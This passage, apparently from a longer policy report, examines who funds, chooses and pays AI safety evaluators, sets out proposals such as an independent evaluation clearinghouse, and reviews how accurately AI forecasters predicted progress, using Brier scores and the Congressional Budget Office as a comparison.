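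Both findings apply to AI evaluators, with some adjustment. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, but this would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the hope of more work was probably enough to make an auditor go easy on a client. METR takes no fees, but its need for access creates a somewhat similar incentive, since a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back. However, METR and Apollo publish much of their work under their own names and have reputations to lose, whereas few people outside the regulator would have read an auditor's report on a textile plant.

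Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three honest evaluators differ in how cautious they are, and would judge a typical new model dangerous 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Developers who can choose will tend to pick the first, and the public will hear of danger 20% of the time. If evaluators were assigned at random, the public would hear of danger 40% of the time.

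### Shared funders and a shared outlook

Some of the strongest distrust of evaluators stems from their perceived ideology more than from AI companies' money. Critics, many of whom support rapid AI development, argue that a small, wealthy movement decided years ago that AI might destroy humanity and then paid for the research, policy staff and evaluators that would confirm it. They say that people who share this belief choose which dangers to test for, cite one another's results and present the outcome as independent science. Legislators, in the critics' view, then write rules that burden startups and open-weight developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

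The critics have evidence for the financial part of this argument. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. The Coefficient Giving grants listed on Epoch's page total about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo, which followed an earlier start-up grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is also concerned about AI risk, supports both METR and Epoch. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

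The evidence of a shared outlook is more mixed. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that it wants to help prevent this. Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone. But Epoch describes its staff as split on whether AI progress will be good for the world, and it makes no policy recommendations. Some of its harshest critics in the FrontierMath dispute were people worried about AI catastrophe, who accused it of helping OpenAI advance.

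METR replies that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that independent donations help it achieve this. Its record partly supports this reply. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, and skeptics of AI hype cited the result widely. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that the model was not a major leap. An organization determined to raise alarm would probably have emphasized the 270-hour estimate more.

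These examples are better evidence that METR's answers can be trusted than that it chooses the right questions. An evaluator worried about losing control of AI will test for that, and may never measure what society loses if a useful model is delayed or refuses harmless requests. Legislators who care more about those losses may find METR's work credible but not legitimate. Fixing this would take funders with different concerns or a way for critics to help choose the tests, not just more disclosure.

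The critics have to explain who else would have paid for the evaluations. Before governments set up their own institutes in 2023, few donors outside this movement were interested in testing AI models for catastrophic risks, and the obvious alternative was money from the models' developers.

### Proposals to change who chooses, pays and tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private evaluators against minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse would assign an evaluator to each audit, so developers could no longer pick their own.

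Garcia and Singh argue that AI safety claims still depend entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. This is broadly true of unreleased models in the United States, but slightly overstated in general, since government institutes also test models and Epoch tests public models as it sees fit. Their proposal would go further than the rules for accountants, whom they use as an example. Public companies must hire an auditor registered with an independent board, but they still choose and pay that auditor.

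The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. As with voluntary access to government evaluators, developers that expect bad results could stay out unless customers or insurers demanded an accredited audit. Assigning evaluators would also do less than it did in Gujarat if only three or four organizations can test the most advanced models. And the clearinghouse could not easily check its evaluators' work. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there may be no instrument that can settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a model is scheming.

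Garcia and Singh chose private evaluators partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent of the president. A federal clearinghouse would have the same problem, because an administration that can turn away a director of CAISSI over a former employer could also pressure the people who accredit and assign evaluators.

Some state legislators have preferred to license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would get some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would similarly have the US evaluator license private auditors. Legal protection gives developers a strong reason to take part, which the clearinghouse does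 not offer. Competing verifiers could also update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the developer would again choose and pay its own verifier, and the stakes would be higher because a lenient one could reduce what the developer owes to victims. Whether the system worked would depend mostly on how willing the attorney general was to withdraw licenses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their labs. It would also let the government block risky training. Apollo Research also argues that meaningful testing requires "embedded evaluators with employee-equivalent access", and METR's three-week exercises suggest that people inside a company find things others cannot. But evaluators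 who stay for months may become more lenient, as inspectors in the supply-chain study seem to have done on return visits. Rotating the evaluators, and having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, would reduce this risk.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is plausible because a company that already works with outside evaluators would find it easier to comply than its rivals, and could help shape standards to suit its own methods. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion but 10% from a challenger earning $500 million. However, the plan applies to frontier developers, so most startups would be exempt. The law could also protect the public even if it benefited Anthropic, since it would let outsiders examine the company and let the government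 stop its training runs. Legislators could test the charge by keeping compulsory access but removing developers' say over who the evaluators are, what standards they apply and what they publish. Sacks would have a much stronger case if Anthropic then withdrew its support.

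## The record of AI forecasters

Readers of an AI evaluation usually cannot repeat the tests, so they judge the evaluator by who pays it and what the developer let it see. They can also check a forecast against what happens. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that something will happen by the end of 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing can both check in January 2027 whether it did, whatever they think of the forecaster's motives or funders. They cannot check a recommendation to delay a new model this way, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

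A forecast can be scored only if it is precise. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes the physicist Anthony Aguirre's statement that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It may be a wise warning, but nobody can score it, because no particular event would prove it wrong.

### Who makes the forecasts

Researchers have surveyed AI scientists for about a decade. In one early survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these forecasts with events six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language model progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both can be correct, since forecasts can be right on average across many skills and still miss a sudden advance in one.

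The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022, and in 2025 it started a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys regularly. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability. It combines the entries into a community forecast and runs contests for people and AI systems.

METR and Epoch AI measure how fast AI is improving, and they or others extend the trend to make forecasts. The result depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. If AI can complete one-hour tasks today, that length will reach about 3.3 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, or eight hours if it doubles every four.

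Scenario writers describe a whole course of events. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. It follows the single path its writers considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance that an AI company will report a serious security breach this year, and Ben gives 80%. If a company reports one, Ana scores 0.49 (0.7 squared) and Ben scores 0.04 (0.2 squared). If none does, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

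The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Ana believes the probability is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and worse if she gives any other answer. She might still exaggerate if she cared more about headlines than about her score.

One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance of a breach is 30%, Ben will beat Ana 30% of the time, although his forecast is much worse. Over ten separate questions of this kind, he would beat her only about 5% of the time. But most serious forecasters' estimates are closer together than Ana's and Ben's. If Ben said 40% each time instead of 80%, he would still have about a 12% chance of beating her after 100 questions.

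This problem is worse for AI because the answers to different questions are linked. In a year of fast progress, someone who expects fast progress will do well on questions about mathematics, programming and revenue, so 20 good scores may be closer to one lucky guess than to 20 separate successes.

A forecaster's score also means little on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A fair test compares forecasters on the same questions.

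### Who missed, and in which direction

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were furthest off on the Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

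Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers, so the experts' better forecasts on AI do not show that experts are better forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about the technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

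Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. The institute notes that the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate projected over a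 full year) by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

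Todd is not a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to review. But he graded his own misses too, and superforecasters and experts ranked in the same order in the tournament. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

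People who follow AI closely predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
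|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
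| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, which few expected. The last row matters most for anyone who advises politicians. AI improved about as fast as the forecasters expected or faster, but the public became far less worried about it than the forecasters had predicted.

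*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

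The 65% also depends on Lifland and Kokotajlo's choice to average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They also reported an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming tasks AI can do grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph. A critic and a supporter could each pick a different number, but only because Lifland and Kokotajlo published all of them.

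Superforecasters, who expected the slowest progress in 2022, have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the spring of 2026, Forecasting Research found that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. A forecaster's record may therefore be a poor guide to whether their next forecast will be too early or too late.

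### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts about as well as the best people, at least on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

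The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute last collected human forecasts in July 2024, from people who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers. The criticism is fair, and the institute listed the old baseline among its own caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026. But the criticism does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, which used current human forecasts.

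*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If AI can do the work, a minority party could afford its own forecasts. But Alexander considers it an open question how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Legislators mostly need this kind, because they want to know what will happen if they pass a bill and if they don't, and they will only observe one of the two.

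Some of the best forecasting systems come from AI developers, including xAI and Google DeepMind. A legislator might reasonably hesitate to ask an AI company's product whether a law regulating that company would work. A long public record of the system's forecasts would help, because others could check whether its errors tended to favor its owner.

### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the closest thing to a public forecaster that both American parties use. It projects federal revenue, spending and deficits for the current year and the following ten. It also reports each year on the errors in its past projections.

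To measure the accuracy of its projections, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) starts with the one it made a few months before the fiscal year began and adds the estimated effects of any laws passed since. It makes this adjustment because the law requires it to assume that Congress will leave current law unchanged, so that its projection gives Congress a baseline for measuring new bills rather than a prediction of what Congress will do. CBO then compares the adjusted projection with what the government actually collected and spent, and compares the error with its average error over past decades. It also posts the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

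For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) reported that it had underestimated revenue by $334 billion, or 6%, which is also its average error since 1983. About $119 billion of this came from customs duties, because President Trump raised tariffs after CBO had made its projection. CBO underestimated spending by 2%, compared with an average error of 3%. It overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP, or 0.3% without customs duties, compared with an average error of 1.1%. CBO published the figures with and without customs duties but kept the larger error as its official measure, as it had in earlier years.

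In the previous year, CBO (2025) had underestimated the deficit by 1.1% of output. A forecaster without a political lean should err in both directions, but two years are too few to show that CBO has no such lean.

Critics use these reports against CBO. In an opinion piece, RealClearMarkets (2026) quoted the errors for 2025 and told members of Congress that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". This is true in the sense that nobody predicts $5 trillion of revenue exactly, but it would justify ignoring CBO only if another forecaster were regularly more accurate.

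*Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report by the spending monitor OpenTheBooks, makes a stronger criticism. It finds CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable but its estimates for major laws far off, including those for the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act. Members of Congress rely on these estimates when they vote. The estimates are also the hardest to check for accuracy, because once a law has passed, nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it. CBO's annual review includes errors in these estimates in its total, so readers cannot easily separate them.

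CBO has nevertheless made projections for 50 years, under Congresses led by each party. When the House Budget Committee asked its director to testify about accuracy in January 2024, he could draw on a series of published reviews (Swagel (2024), in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections*). A year later the same committee, under Republican control, cited CBO's latest projection to draw attention to a "staggering" $1.9 trillion deficit, and raised no doubts about the forecaster (House Budget Committee (2025), in *Congressional Budget Office Updates Baseline*). *CBO slashes economic growth forecast for 2025* (Hussein, 2025) reported that September that CBO had lowered its growth forecast as the Republican president's tariffs pushed up inflation.

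Publishing its errors probably helps CBO, because its defenders can answer a general charge of incompetence with a specific number. But this is unlikely to be the main reason CBO has lasted. As the budget debate of 1995 showed, Congress cannot apply some of its own laws without CBO's estimates. No law depends on an AI forecast in this way, so an AI forecaster with an equally good record would be much easier to ignore or close.

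### What a good record leaves out

Forecasters tend to ask questions they can score later. Benchmarks are ideal because they produce a number on a known date, but Epoch AI warns that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once, while RE-Bench sets single tasks with quick feedback. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about when AI will be able to do AI research without people.

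Important questions are often hard to settle even after the fact, and a developer can make a forecast about its own product impossible to score. One question in the survey for 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, and the organizers had to cancel the question.

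For vaguer concepts, organizers sometimes use people's opinions to settle a question. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, a question about AGI depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that it has arrived. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. This forecast is partly about what the panelists will think, which readers can easily miss. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers noticed an error involving another question framed this way.

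A useful warning can also worsen the score of the person who gives it. Suppose an evaluator gives a 60% chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down a hospital within a year, and a rival gives 5%. Because of the warning, the developer fixes the weakness, and no hospital shuts down. The evaluator scores 0.36 and the rival a better 0.0025, although the evaluator may have saved lives. CBO's rule about current law suggests the partial remedy of forecasting what will happen if nobody acts. But CBO can estimate a new law's effect on the budget and adjust for it, while nobody knows how to make a similar adjustment for an attack that did not happen.

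Scores are least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. Over a century these estimates imply very different policies, but ten years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish them. The chance of such a decade is 99% by the first estimate and 90% by the second, so a reader who began with equal confidence in both forecasters should end with only 52% confidence in the first.

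The 2022 tournament was designed partly to test whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose forecasts of catastrophic risk to trust. So far accuracy has not shown this, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about such risk.

Feedback is slow even on less distant questions. When the institute scored the tournament about three years after it began, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the next group will resolve in 2030. Members of the US House face election every two years, so a member who needed a forecast may have left by the time the forecaster has a convincing record on the question. The forecaster may also have changed methods by then.

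### Whether politicians listen to accurate forecasters

There seems to be no direct evidence that accuracy has changed which AI forecasters politicians listen to. In the existing examples, people use a forecaster's mistakes to support a position they already hold, much as the parties cite different science. In September 2026 the conservative site Townhall published *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), which used a failed prediction about radiologists' jobs to argue against AI "doomerism". The prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns about the dangers of AI. Hinton has admitted the mistake, but one forecast about one occupation is little evidence of whether people could lose control of AI. Someone on the other side could as easily use the 2054 estimate to dismiss every researcher who thinks the dangers are remote.

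Researchers could test whether full records would do better than such anecdotes by giving legislators the same set of AI forecasts, showing a random half of the legislators how accurate each forecaster had been, and comparing whose numbers the two groups used in a later debate. The Brazilian mayors in the earlier experiment were willing to pay more for evidence from larger studies, so some politicians care about the quality of evidence. Members of Congress voting on AI may respond differently because they will usually have a party position to defend, which the mayors did not have on their subject.
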